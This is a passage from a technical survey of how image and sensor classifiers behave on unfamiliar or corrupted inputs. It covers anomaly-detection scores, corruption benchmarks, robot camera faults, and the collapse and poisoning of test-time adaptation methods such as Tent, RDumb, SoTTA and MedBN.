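Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern on more ordinary changes. They used eight datasets, with shifts such as blurred faces, sketches of familiar objects and skin images from patients in another country. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs usually moved towards one constant answer. It was close to the best answer available to a model that cannot use the input at all:

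$$f^{*}=\arg\min_{f}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(f,y_i)$$

Here the y_i are the N training labels and 𝓛 is the training loss. For an ordinary classifier, the solution is each class's share of the training data, or 10% each for ten equally common classes. But if 95% of the training scans in a medical dataset were healthy, the constant answer would be "healthy" with 95% confidence, so reversion does not always make a model less confident.

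Kang and colleagues traced the effect through the layers. A trained layer responds strongly to only a few directions in its input, and the activations from normal images lie mostly along them. Activations from unusual images lie partly outside those directions, so each layer passes on a weaker signal. By the last layers, the output depends mainly on the biases, which are constants that a layer adds regardless of its input. They also calculated the output with no signal entering a late layer and found that it was close to the constant answer.

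Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Digits that an attacker had altered produced larger activations than normal digits did, and outputs further from the constant. In a network that estimates a person's age from a photograph, blur had the expected effect, but impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, increased the activations and raised the estimated ages. They suggest that the network may have learned to treat rough texture as wrinkles.

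The formula for the gap between two logits shows how both findings can be true. Hein and colleagues keep the content of the image fixed and increase α, so the first term eventually becomes much larger than the constants. Kang and colleagues keep the image at its ordinary scale and change its content. If the new content matches the learned weights poorly, the first term shrinks and the constants determine the output. A search like Nguyen and colleagues' finds content that matches the weights unusually well within the normal range of brightness. Sensor faults could have either effect, since blur tends to weaken the signal, while overexposure and speckle can strengthen it.

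A designer can use reversion by choosing the constant answer that a model reverts to. Kang and colleagues trained a model to predict a reward of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, so the model abstained more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier given the same option almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the right answer in its training data.

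### The first detection scores

An anomaly score is a number meant to be higher for more unusual inputs. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed the simplest one for classifiers in 2016, based on the maximum softmax probability. Kimin Lee and colleagues followed in 2018 with the Mahalanobis distance, and Weitang Liu and colleagues in 2020 with energy. With the signs arranged so that higher means more unusual, the three are:

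$$A_{\text{softmax}}(x)=1-\max_k p_k(x)$$

$$A_{\text{Mahalanobis}}(x)=\min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(e(x)-\mu_c)$$

$$A_{\text{energy}}(x)=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k(x)}$$

The Mahalanobis score measures how far the features e(x), the activations just before the last layer, are from μ_c, the average features of the nearest class. The covariance matrix Σ describes how normal features vary, and a deviation counts for more in directions where they hardly vary.

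Energy retains information that softmax discards. Suppose one image produces the logits 12, 2 and 2 and another produces 5, −5 and −5. The gaps between the logits are the same, so softmax gives both images 99.99% confidence. Their energies are −12 and −5, so the energy score marks the second as more unusual. This helps if unfamiliar images produce weak signals, as Kang and colleagues often found.

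Researchers usually compare anomaly scores by AUROC, the probability that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one, where 0.5 is chance. In Hein and colleagues' 2018 tests, the confidence of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network separated CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.85. A threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers. On searched noise the AUROC was 0.035, which means the network was nearly always more confident on the noise than on a real photograph.

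### Why likelihood also fails

A generative model seems better suited to the task because it learns p(x), the probability density of the images themselves, and should assign a low density to images unlike those it was trained on. Nguyen and colleagues suggested in 2014 that generative models might be harder to fool, but the ones available then could not handle ImageNet.

In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported that generative models they had trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles gave *higher* likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images left out of training. Likelihood therefore could not be relied on to flag unfamiliar images.

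One reason is that the densest point of a distribution can be very unlike a typical sample. A small color image consists of 3,072 numbers. If each followed a standard bell curve around zero, the densest point would be all zeros, which is a flat grey image. Almost all random samples would lie about 55 units from that point. The grey image would have a higher likelihood than any of them, though it would look nothing like them.

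In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) illustrate a deeper problem. Whether an input x is anomalous depends on the ratio p(x | anomalous)/p(x), and a model of normal data supplies only the denominator. In their example, normal values follow a bell curve around 0 and anomalous ones follow a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the normal data gives an AUROC of 0.86, because it also flags very low values. A badly wrong model that places the normal data far to the left reaches 0.92. They found the same conflict on real data, where making a density model of ImageNet features steadily worse made it steadily better at detecting foreign images.

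### The 2025 case against common detectors

Li and colleagues extend this criticism to the scores that rely on classifiers. The softmax and energy scores depend on how strongly the logits favor particular labels, and the Mahalanobis score depends on how far the features are from those of the training images. An input can come from a different distribution without any of these scores detecting it. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested it on images of dogs. The network didn't need to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs to separate cats from vehicles, so the features of dogs fell almost exactly on those of cats. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance.

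Confidence can also be low for normal images. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label may be reasonable and a classifier's confidence in any one of them can be low. Li and colleagues used scores based on the logits to separate such photographs from images of classes outside the training set, and the AUROC was only about 0.6. Across 14 networks and several datasets of outside classes, thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of the images from outside classes.

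To find out how much better any feature-based score could do, researchers trained a simple classifier on features from both normal images and foreign ones, which a real detector would not have in advance. Even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet images, the classifier's AUROC was more than five points below perfect on the hardest comparison. Actual detectors did worse, partly because they gave weight to features that did not help. Selecting the useful features raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by over ten points on average, but the best selection for one foreign dataset made detection worse on others.

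Common remedies have the same weakness. Adding a class for "anything else" works only if its training examples resemble later inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters and mice. Training a network to be uncertain about a broad set of outliers improved the detection of most new classes, but it lowered accuracy on familiar objects in altered images by more than ten percentage points, which makes it a poor choice for a classifier that must read traffic lights in fog.

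Confidence scores may still help operators, who often care more about whether an answer is wrong than about where the input came from. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed their score for detecting both errors and unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues found that outputs tend to become less certain as inputs become stranger, so the scores should help somewhat on many realistic shifts. They do not help with the dogs, which the network confidently mislabels. Li and colleagues concede that the simple scores remain competitive with newer methods and that extensive pretraining generally improves detection. The scores are useful as weak evidence, but an operator who relies on one should test it against the kinds of anomaly that the deployment is likely to produce.

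### From ImageNet-C to robots with failing cameras

A separate line of research measures how much accuracy a model loses on damaged inputs, whether or not anyone detects them. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released ImageNet-C, which Gupta and Passerone describe as a set of 75 common corruptions covering noise, blur, weather and digital distortion. These are 15 types at five strengths. For each type c, the benchmark divides a model's error rates E, summed over the strengths s, by those of AlexNet, and then averages the ratios:

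$$\text{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

In the original results, ResNet-50, a much stronger network than AlexNet, made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean photographs but only about 23% fewer on corrupted ones. That result is now dated, but the corrupted images are still used, including as test streams for models that keep adapting during deployment.

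ImageNet-C scores each damaged photograph separately, but a robot has to keep acting while a fault begins and ends, and its mistakes alter what its cameras record next. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests this in simulation with 17 policies, which are models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. Averaged over 20 kinds of disturbance that begin while a task is running, success rates were 26.5 percentage points lower than in undisturbed runs. The success rate of the best policy, LingBot-VA, fell from 98.5% to 81.8%.

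Three of the disturbances affect the cameras. In a frame-stream fault, images go missing, repeat or freeze for a while. In a dropout, one camera stops delivering usable images and later recovers. Camera motion covers shaking, drift and lasting displacement.

| Policy | No disturbance | Frame-stream fault | Camera dropout | Camera motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 96.0% | 89.7% | 16.6% |
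| Cosmos Policy | 97.5% | 91.7% | 80.8% | 75.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 87.9% | 56.7% | 38.3% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 88.8% | 65.8% | 16.3% |
| Anchor-Align | 91.3% | 75.4% | 39.2% | 12.1% |

Most of these policies performed better when pictures were missing than when pictures were clear but taken from an unexpected angle, possibly because a policy can sometimes work without one camera for a moment, whereas a displaced camera gives it plausible but wrong information about where things are. Success rates also differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. During a camera dropout, π0.5 succeeded 98% of the time in one group of tasks and 20% in another.

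A model that handles one fault well may handle others badly. FastWAM tolerated dropouts best of the five, but when noise, blur or similar damage affected its images from the start of a task, its average success rate was about 10%, compared with 92% for π0.5.

The benchmark also included runs in which the robot paused after a disturbance began. Pausing raised average success across all 20 disturbances by 19 to 28 points for four of the five policies in the table, but lowered it by 16 points for OpenVLA-OFT. With a pause, π0.5 scored 93.1% on each of camera motion, dropouts, lighting changes and frame-stream faults. Identical scores on such different problems suggest that the pause outlasted them, so the gains may be smaller for faults that do not go away.

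When a camera recovers, the simulation does not reset the objects. If the arm knocked over a bowl during the dropout, the bowl stays knocked over, so the task can fail long after the fault has ended, even if the policy has stored nothing. To test the policy itself for lasting harm, an experimenter would have to wait until the camera was working again, then give the same fresh scene to the exposed policy and an identical policy that was never exposed.

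### How fixed models age

Inputs can also change so slowly that no single one looks unusual. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, studied this with 37,921 American high-school portraits from 1905 to 2013, a sample of 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, and the titles and abstracts of scientific papers from 2000 to 2025. They divided each timeline into periods, trained a model on everything up to period i, and tested it on every period j. The results fill a grid:

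$$M_{ij}=\text{performance on period } j \text{ of the model trained through period } i$$

Entries with j greater than i show how a model performs on data from after its training cutoff.

The models that were most accurate on data from their own period lost accuracy fastest afterwards. Holzinger and Colletti attribute this to local, highly distinctive features, such as a hairstyle in a portrait, which help a lot at first but are often the ones that change most. They also used large pretrained networks, training only a small final part of each. These networks started out less accurate and declined more slowly.

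For an operator, a model that declines faster can still be the better choice for years if it starts higher. For example, a model that falls from 95% to 88% remains better than one that falls from 85% to 83%. The pretrained networks may also have had an unfair advantage, because their original training data probably included photographs and text from the later periods. If so, the "future" data was new only to the part that Holzinger and Colletti trained.

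A copy of the 1970 portrait classifier left unused for decades would do just as badly on portraits from 2010 as one in constant use, so this kind of ageing is not state corruption.

### What fixed weights guarantee

For a classifier with fixed weights θ and no other stored state, the output at step t depends only on the current input:

$$y_t=f_\theta(x_t)$$

A fixed classifier's output does not depend on earlier inputs, so a copy that has been shown a stream of nonsense classifies later images exactly as an unexposed copy does. This is true however long the stream was and however wrong the answers were at the time.

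The guarantee covers only the classifier. Earlier inputs can still affect later results through a camera that adjusts its exposure over time, a program that averages the last ten labels, or a monitor's pool of past scores. The guarantee also fails if the classifier keeps updating the averages that some networks use to normalise their activations, because those averages then depend on earlier inputs.

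## From 2020: models that keep learning from the inputs they receive

The averages that can break this guarantee belong to batch normalisation, a standard component of image classifiers. In 2020 several research groups began deliberately updating these averages while a model was in use, because this made it more accurate on corrupted images. Some also updated a few of the model's weights after every batch of inputs. Both practices are forms of test-time adaptation, which means updating a model during deployment using the unlabelled inputs it receives. An adapting model can recover much of the accuracy that a fixed one loses on images with fog or static, but a bad input can now affect how it handles later ones.

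### Re-estimating the normal range of activations

The layers of an image network produce activations in channels, each of which responds to one kind of visual pattern. Batch normalisation rescales every channel so that the next layer receives values in a familiar range:

$$z'=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}+\beta$$

Here μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, the scale γ and the shift β are learned weights, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A fixed classifier uses a mean and variance saved from training. Suppose a channel had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and fog changes these to 0.4 and 0.5. Normalizing with the saved values gives the foggy activations a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.25, a narrow range that later layers rarely received before. Recomputing the mean and variance from the current batch of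 images restores the normalized mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, found that this simple step raised a network's accuracy from 17.3% to 27.9% on one long stream of corrupted photographs. If the network discards the statistics after each batch, a batch of nonsense reduces accuracy only on the images in that batch.

The step works badly when the images in a batch are too similar. If all 64 images show cars, subtracting the batch average removes part of what marks them as cars. Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022) point out in *NOTE* that a vehicle's camera on a highway produces a stream of such similar images. Most adaptation methods that did well on shuffled images made far more errors when neighboring images tended to belong to the same class. Their method departs from the saved statistics only when an image differs from them by more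 than chance would explain. It learns from a small memory that it keeps balanced across predicted classes. Its error rate was 21.1% on the ordered stream and 17.6% on the shuffled one.

### Tent: learning from the model's own confidence

Dequan Wang and colleagues introduced Tent in 2020, and many later methods build on it. It uses the entropy of the model's output, which is zero when the model gives one class a probability of 100% and highest when it spreads the probability evenly:

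$$H(p)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log p_k$$

For each batch, Tent does the following:

1. It recomputes the mean and variance in every batch-normalisation layer.
2. It labels the images and calculates the average entropy of its predictions.
3. It changes γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers this entropy, and leaves all other weights alone.
4. It keeps the new γ and β for the next batch.

The reasoning is that corruption tends to make a classifier both less certain and less accurate, so training it to be more certain may also make it more accurate. This often works in the short run. But the fourth step gives Tent stored state, so each batch can affect all later ones.

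### How confident mistakes become training signals

With two classes, the direction of Tent's update is easy to calculate. Let g be the gap between the two logits and p the probability of the first class. Then

$$\frac{dH}{dg}=-g\,p\,(1-p)$$

Lowering the entropy therefore widens the gap, whichever class is ahead. The formula doesn't use the correct label, so if the model gives a photograph of a cat a 60% probability of being a dog, the update pushes it further towards "dog". The push is strongest at about 82% confidence, so a fairly confident mistake has more influence than a barely confident one.

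All images share the same γ and β, so an update from one photograph changes the predictions for others. The model then labels more borderline cats in the next batch as dogs, and the next update uses these wrong labels. If nothing stops this, the model ends up predicting only a few classes. A model that labels every image "dog" with complete certainty has an entropy of zero, the best possible score on Tent's objective, but its accuracy is 0.1% if there are 1,000 equally common classes.

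Press and colleagues reproduced the process in a model simple enough to draw on paper. The model had to separate two clouds of points after they rotated the points slightly and added noise, mostly at right angles to the direction that distinguished the clouds. Entropy minimisation found an accurate solution at both noise levels they tried. It stayed there when the noise was moderate, but when the noise was stronger it moved on to a solution with low entropy and low accuracy. An operator who watched only the early improvement would have had no reason to stop the adaptation. In a real network, the weights also grew steadily during adaptation, but the growth became noticeable only after accuracy had fallen, so it could not serve as an early warning.

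Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

### RDumb and streams of 7.5 million images

By 2022 researchers knew that a model adapted with Tent could become less accurate than the same model without adaptation, a failure that Press and colleagues call collapse. Several newer methods included safeguards against it. The usual test was a stream of 750,000 images covering the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions in turn, each at its highest severity, and most of the safeguarded methods passed.

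Press and colleagues suspected that this stream was too short and too uneven in difficulty. They built a benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions, with 7.5 million images per run. Every image has two corruptions. Over successive images, one weakens in small steps while the other strengthens, and then a third begins to replace the second. To keep the difficulty constant, they first measured how accurately an ordinary network, ResNet-50, classified images under each combination of corruptions and strengths, using more than 463 million test images. They then chose sequences of these combinations that kept its accuracy near 34% (easy), 17% (medium) or 2% (hard). Each difficulty level has nine runs, which combine three orders of corruption with three speeds of change.

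Two of the safeguarded methods, CoTTA and EATA, matter most for later work. CoTTA trains the model on averaged predictions from a slowly changing copy of itself, and resets a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every step. EATA learns only from images for which the model's predictions have low entropy and differ from most of its earlier predictions, and it penalises large changes from the original weights. ETA is EATA without the penalty.

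RDumb, the method that Press and colleagues proposed as a minimal baseline, is ETA with one addition. After every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images, it puts all the weights back to their original values. These are the average accuracies over whole runs:

| Method | Older, shorter stream | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Batch statistics only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
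| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

ETA was the best of the existing methods on the shorter stream but among the worst on the medium setting. CoTTA, which was designed for changing conditions, scored less than half as high on the medium setting as a model that did not adapt at all.

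The second row of the table helps show what caused the damage. Tent normalises each batch in the same way as the statistics-only method, but it also carries γ and β over from one batch to the next. It scored 26.5 points lower on the medium setting, so nearly all of that gap must come from changes that earlier batches made to those weights. This is close to a demonstration of state corruption, but the corruptions in the stream never stop, and nobody tested the collapsed model on clean photographs afterwards. A model that gives only a few labels would almost certainly do poorly on them.

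EATA held up in the table's results, but not with every network. With a vision transformer, a different design from ResNet-50, it was more accurate than the unadapted model on the shorter stream (44.4% versus 40.1%) but less accurate on the medium setting (38.5% versus 42.0%). Doubling the penalty meant to limit changes to the weights lowered EATA's accuracy to 16.5%. RDumb reached 50.2%.

Resetting ETA sacrifices little accuracy because it learns quickly. On each corruption that Press and colleagues used for tuning, its accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then fell more slowly than it had risen. Accuracy on the tuning corruptions was similar with resets every 1,000 steps (46.7%) and every 2,000 steps (46.4%), but fell to 42.1% with resets every 125 steps.

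Unlike the other safeguards, a fixed reset also guarantees operators that no input, however strange, can influence the weights for more than 1,000 steps. It does not limit what can go wrong within those steps.

### Resetting when predictions narrow

A timer resets the model whether or not it is failing. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) compared accuracy in the ten batches before and after each reset on the hard setting. About 40% of RDumb's resets lowered accuracy, by 11.6 points on average. After such a drop, the model took an average of 214 batches to regain its earlier accuracy, a fifth of the time until the next reset.

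Their alternative resets the model when its predictions become concentrated on too few classes. For each batch it averages the logits over all images, applies softmax to get one set of probabilities p̂, and computes

$$C_t=\sum_{c}\hat p_{t,c}\log\hat p_{t,c}$$

This score is the negative entropy of the averaged prediction. For 1,000 classes, it ranges from −6.9, when the prediction is spread evenly, to 0, when it falls entirely on one class. The method also keeps a running average of the score and triggers a reset as soon as the current score exceeds that average.

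How far the score exceeds the average determines how much of the network to reset:

$$r_t=r_0+\lambda_r\,(C_t-\bar C_{t-1})$$

Here r_t is the share of layers that the method resets to their original weights, r_0 is the minimum share, and λ_r controls how fast the share grows. The method resets layers starting from the output end, because earlier research found that wrong labels damage the last layers first. In a network with 15 layers, a share of one half resets the last eight. Another term in the training objective pulls important weights back towards an average of their values before earlier resets, so the model does not lose everything it has learned.

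After each reset, the running average restarts at a deliberately high value and drifts down towards the current score. On a perfectly stable stream it would eventually reach that score, and ordinary variation would then be enough to cause another reset. The trigger therefore depends partly on the time since the last reset, and it will raise false alarms. Lim and colleagues argue that these do little harm, because a batch with very lopsided predictions is bad to learn from even if the model is working well. When they made the trigger more sensitive in one test, accuracy rose.

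The table shows average accuracies on Press and colleagues' benchmark. ROID is a newer adaptation method that keeps mixing the original weights back into the current ones. ReservoirTTA is a 2025 add-on for streams in which conditions recur.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| ETA with resets every 1,000 steps | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| ETA with ReservoirTTA | 48.9% | 42.0% | 1.2% |
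| ETA with adaptive resets | 51.2% | 41.9% | 17.1% |
| ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID with resets every 1,000 steps | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID with ReservoirTTA | 50.9% | 40.9% | 13.7% |
| ROID with adaptive resets | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

Lim and colleagues describe the result on the hard setting as a 44% improvement on the previous best, which is a relative figure for a gain of 6.8 percentage points. On the easier settings the advantage is small, and ReservoirTTA sometimes matches or beats the adaptive method. These figures can't be compared directly with those from 2023, because Lim and colleagues reran the older methods in their own code, and EATA's accuracy on the hard setting came out at 0.8% instead of 8.7%.

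Choosing when to reset and which layers to reset both improved accuracy. In a smaller test on ROID, the full method reached 21.4% on the hard setting, compared with 17.2% when resets came at a fixed interval of 20,000 steps and 16.0% when adaptive resets covered the whole network. The full method's resets still lowered accuracy 38% of the time, about as often as RDumb's, but the average drop was only 2.5 points and recovery took 32 batches.

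Resets erase some useful learning. When Lim and colleagues cycled 20 times through four corruptions that the unadapted model could hardly handle, ROID's accuracy rose from 35.3% on the first pass to 38.0% on the last. With resets every 1,000 steps it barely improved, while with adaptive resets it rose to 43.0%. So exposure to noise can leave a model better prepared for the same noise later. Repeated exposure can also make a model worse, as when ETA's accuracy fell from 41.2% to 34.2% on a similar cycle through pictures in different visual styles.

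The average of past weights is kept through a reset, so it can carry damage across. When Lim and colleagues delayed ETA's resets slightly, so that more of the weights from just before each reset entered the average, mean accuracy on the repeating corruptions fell from 36.9% to 28.3%. Plain ETA, which has no resets and no stored average, scored 35.9%, so restoring a model from a damaged average can be worse than never resetting it.

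### A study that found no collapse

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested the statistics-only method, Tent and EATA on CIFAR-10-C, which has the same 15 corruptions as ImageNet-C but small images in ten classes. Tent raised average accuracy by 13.3 points but lowered accuracy in 6 of the 75 combinations of corruption and strength. Most of these were mild, such as slight brightening, and the original model was already accurate on them. The largest loss they mention is 1.1 points.

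They also ran a stream of 256 batches through six strong corruptions without a reset. Two of the corruptions, Gaussian noise and motion blur, appeared again after 160 batches of others. Tent scored 74.4% on Gaussian noise the first time and 76.4% the second, and its score on motion blur was stable. The statistics-only method scored 72.46% on Gaussian noise both times, as expected if it keeps nothing between batches. None of the three methods showed any sign of collapse.

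The stream had only 256 steps, too few for RDumb to have reset even once, whereas a full run of Press and colleagues' benchmark has about 117,000. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because Press and colleagues also ran Tent on CIFAR-10-C for 100 million images, 13 times as many as in their ImageNet runs, and it did not collapse there either.

Another possible explanation is the difficulty of the inputs. At the strongest level of corruption, Guha Majumdar and Saha's unadapted model was still right 56% of the time, so most of the labels that Tent reinforced were correct. On Press and colleagues' easy setting, the unadapted model was right only 34% of the time, and Tent collapsed. But difficulty doesn't explain every result either. In Lim and colleagues' tests on the easy setting, an unadapted vision transformer was right 54.9% of the time, nearly the same as on CIFAR-10-C, yet with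 ETA it averaged only 45.1%.

The remaining possible explanations are the number of classes, the kind of noise, the network and the size of each update, all of which differed between the studies. More classes might make collapse more likely, since ten-class CIFAR-10-C seems safe. Lim and colleagues suspect the opposite, because predictions become lopsided more easily with fewer classes. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so a model's stability on CIFAR-10-C is weak evidence that it will be stable in a harder deployment.

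EATA's stability in this study is even weaker evidence, because EATA hardly adapted. Its accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of the statistics-only method on average. Guha Majumdar and Saha attribute this to its filtering of unreliable images, but its filter for repetitive predictions may be the real cause. This second filter skips an image if the cosine similarity between its prediction and the running average of past predictions is above 0.05. If the prediction is fully certain and the average is spread evenly over K classes, the similarity is 1/√K. That is 0.03 for 1,000 classes, but 0.32 for the ten classes in CIFAR-10-C, so with this threshold EATA would skip nearly every image in that dataset.

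### When the stream contains images that do not belong

In all these tests, every image showed something the model had a label for. A real stream also contains anomalous inputs (contamination), and batch normalisation lets them affect how the model processes other inputs in the same batch.

Take one channel and a batch of 64 activations. Sixty-one are normal, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and three are outliers at 20. The batch statistics become

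$$\mu=\frac{3\times 20}{64}\approx 0.94,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{61\times 1+3\times 400}{64}-0.94^2\approx 18.8$$

so the standard deviation is about 4.3. Normalisation now turns a normal activation of 1 into 0.01 and one of −1 into −0.45. Values that should be 2 apart are less than 0.5 apart, and nearly all of them are negative. The later layers receive a faint, shifted version of 61 perfectly good images because of three bad ones.

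How long a bad batch affects the model depends on what the model keeps. If it computes new statistics for every batch, the effect ends with the batch. Some methods instead keep a running average, for example 80% of the old value and 20% of the new. The bad batch then raises the stored standard deviation from 1 to about 2.1. This state corruption is temporary because clean batches bring the average back towards normal, to about 1.2 after ten batches. Tent's γ and β do not automatically return towards normal in this way. After a bad batch changes them, only later updates or a reset can change them back.

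An attacker can exploit the shared statistics. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, showed that malicious images making up 5% of a batch could change the model's predictions on other users' unaltered images. They assumed the attacker knows the model's weights and can read the rest of the batch, which an outsider normally could not do. With a fixed classifier, even this attacker could change only the predictions on their own images.

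### Screening what the model learns from

Gong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *SoTTA*, measured how much accidental contamination hurts. They mixed the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C with an equal number of images that did not belong, and counted accuracy only on the ones that did:

| Added images | No adaptation | Batch statistics only | Tent | EATA | SoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 78.4% | 81.0% | 82.4% | 82.2% |
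| Photographs of other objects | 57.7% | 76.6% | 74.3% | 63.9% | 81.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 57.7% | 75.2% | 71.2% | 56.3% | 81.6% |
| Attacker's images | 57.7% | 55.9% | 68.9% | 70.9% | 84.5% |
| Random static | 57.7% | 54.8% | 52.1% | 36.0% | 80.0% |

Tent's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 52.1%, below that of the unadapted model, so Tent can do harm even on CIFAR-10-C. Most of that fall is probably not lasting damage, because the statistics-only method, which learns no weights, dropped almost as far on static. EATA ended 19 points below the statistics-only method, which suggests that its weights were damaged. EATA had been one of the most stable methods on Press and colleagues' long streams, so stability on a long stream doesn't guarantee that a method will tolerate noisy input.

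SoTTA, their own method, has two defences. The first is a memory of 64 images from which the model learns. An image enters only if the model's confidence in its prediction is high, at least 99% for CIFAR-10-C, and the memory is kept balanced across predicted classes. The model tended to give most of the static the same few labels, so this balance stops static from filling the memory even if some of it passes the confidence test.

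The second defence changes the objective. Instead of minimising the entropy at the current weights Θ, SoTTA minimises the worst entropy within a small distance ρ of them:

$$\min_{\Theta}\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\;H(x;\Theta+\epsilon)$$

The new objective favors solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect, which limits the damage from bad images that get through. Gong and colleagues found that under plain entropy minimisation the model gradually adapted to the static while its accuracy on real images fell, which did not happen with the new objective.

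Neither defence is enough by itself. On the stream with static, the memory alone gave 58.9%, the changed objective alone gave 60.5%, and the two together gave 80.0%. Filtering by confidence without balancing the classes gave only 34.9%, even on the stream with no added images, presumably because a model that learns only from its most confident answers speeds up the loop that leads to collapse.

A confidence filter also works only if the model has low confidence in its predictions for bad images. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, found that malicious images designed by an attacker tend to get confident predictions. When 20% of the images in a batch were malicious, at least 15% of those that passed SoTTA's or ETA's filter were malicious. The filters removed only slightly more malicious images than random selection would have.

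### Replacing the mean with the median

Park and colleagues instead changed the statistics themselves. Their method, MedBN, subtracts the median of each channel in place of the mean, since an attacker cannot move the median arbitrarily far without controlling half the values. They tested it against an attacker who tries to make the model give one chosen image a particular wrong label:

| Test | Malicious share | Attack success, mean | Attack success, median |
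|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, batch statistics only | 20% | 83.9% | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-10-C, Tent | 20% | 72.4% | 18.4% |
| CIFAR-10-C, SoTTA | 20% | 21.5% | 7.8% |
| ImageNet-C, batch statistics only | 10% | 97.8% | 0.4% |

Without an attack, the defense raised the statistics-only method's error rate slightly on CIFAR-10-C, from 14.9% to 15.2%, and by about three points on ImageNet-C. The defense weakens as the attacker's share of the batch grows. With 80 malicious images in a batch of 200, attacks on CIFAR-10-C succeeded 38% of the time against the defense and more than 99% of the time against the ordinary mean.

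MedBN fixes only half of the problem in the batch of 64. The median activation is close to 0, so the normal values are no longer shifted. But MedBN still measures the spread by averaging squared distances, now from the median, and the three outliers keep the standard deviation at about 4.4. Normal activations of 1 and −1 therefore become 0.23 and −0.23, which are correctly centred but much too small. Park and colleagues also tried using a median to measure the spread. This defended strongly against attacks but made the model substantially less accurate, so they kept the average.

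The attacks in the table hit a single batch after a run of clean ones. When the attacker tampered with every batch to cause as many errors as possible, Tent's error rate on CIFAR-10-C was 35.7% with the mean and 25.8% with the median. Both are well above the rate without an attack, so the median slows the build-up of damage but does not prevent it.

### Sensor data in 2026

Work on contaminated streams has mostly used photographs. In *Beyond Clean Data*, Wang, Wang and Gao (2026) extended it to time series, such as the readings of a phone's motion sensors. They used two datasets, one for recognising human activities and one for diagnosing faults in machinery. By default, half of every batch was contamination, of five kinds: attacks, data from a similar task, environmental sounds, random noise, and distorted copies of normal recordings.

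They propose an objective that avoids assigning labels to the inputs at all. It treats the recordings in a batch as particles that attract one another, more strongly if they are already close and if the model is confident about both. A weak repulsion keeps them from collapsing into a single point. A wrong label therefore can't directly become a training target, although confidence still decides which recordings count most. Their scores use macro-F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms and gives every class equal weight:

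| Method | Activities, average | Activities, worst | Machine faults, average | Machine faults, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoTTA | 73.9% | 49.5% | 63.7% | 37.5% |
| SoTTA | 82.5% | 82.4% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| ACCUP | 83.9% | 81.2% | 80.3% | 76.5% |
| ACCUP with the new objective | 84.8% | 82.7% | 93.0% | 92.0% |

The worst scores come from the most harmful of the five kinds of contamination. They matter because a method's score can vary widely from one kind to another. On machine faults, RoTTA, an image method built for changing conditions, scored 91.1% under attack but 37.5% when the contamination came from a similar task. ACCUP, designed for time series, gained little from the new objective on activities but nearly 13 points on machine faults.

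SoTTA's scores on machine faults stayed between 81.10% and 81.15% for all five kinds of contamination. It may have screened out everything harmful, or it may have barely changed the model. The unadapted model's score would show which, but Wang and colleagues left it out of their tables, so we also can't tell from the tables which of these methods collapsed.

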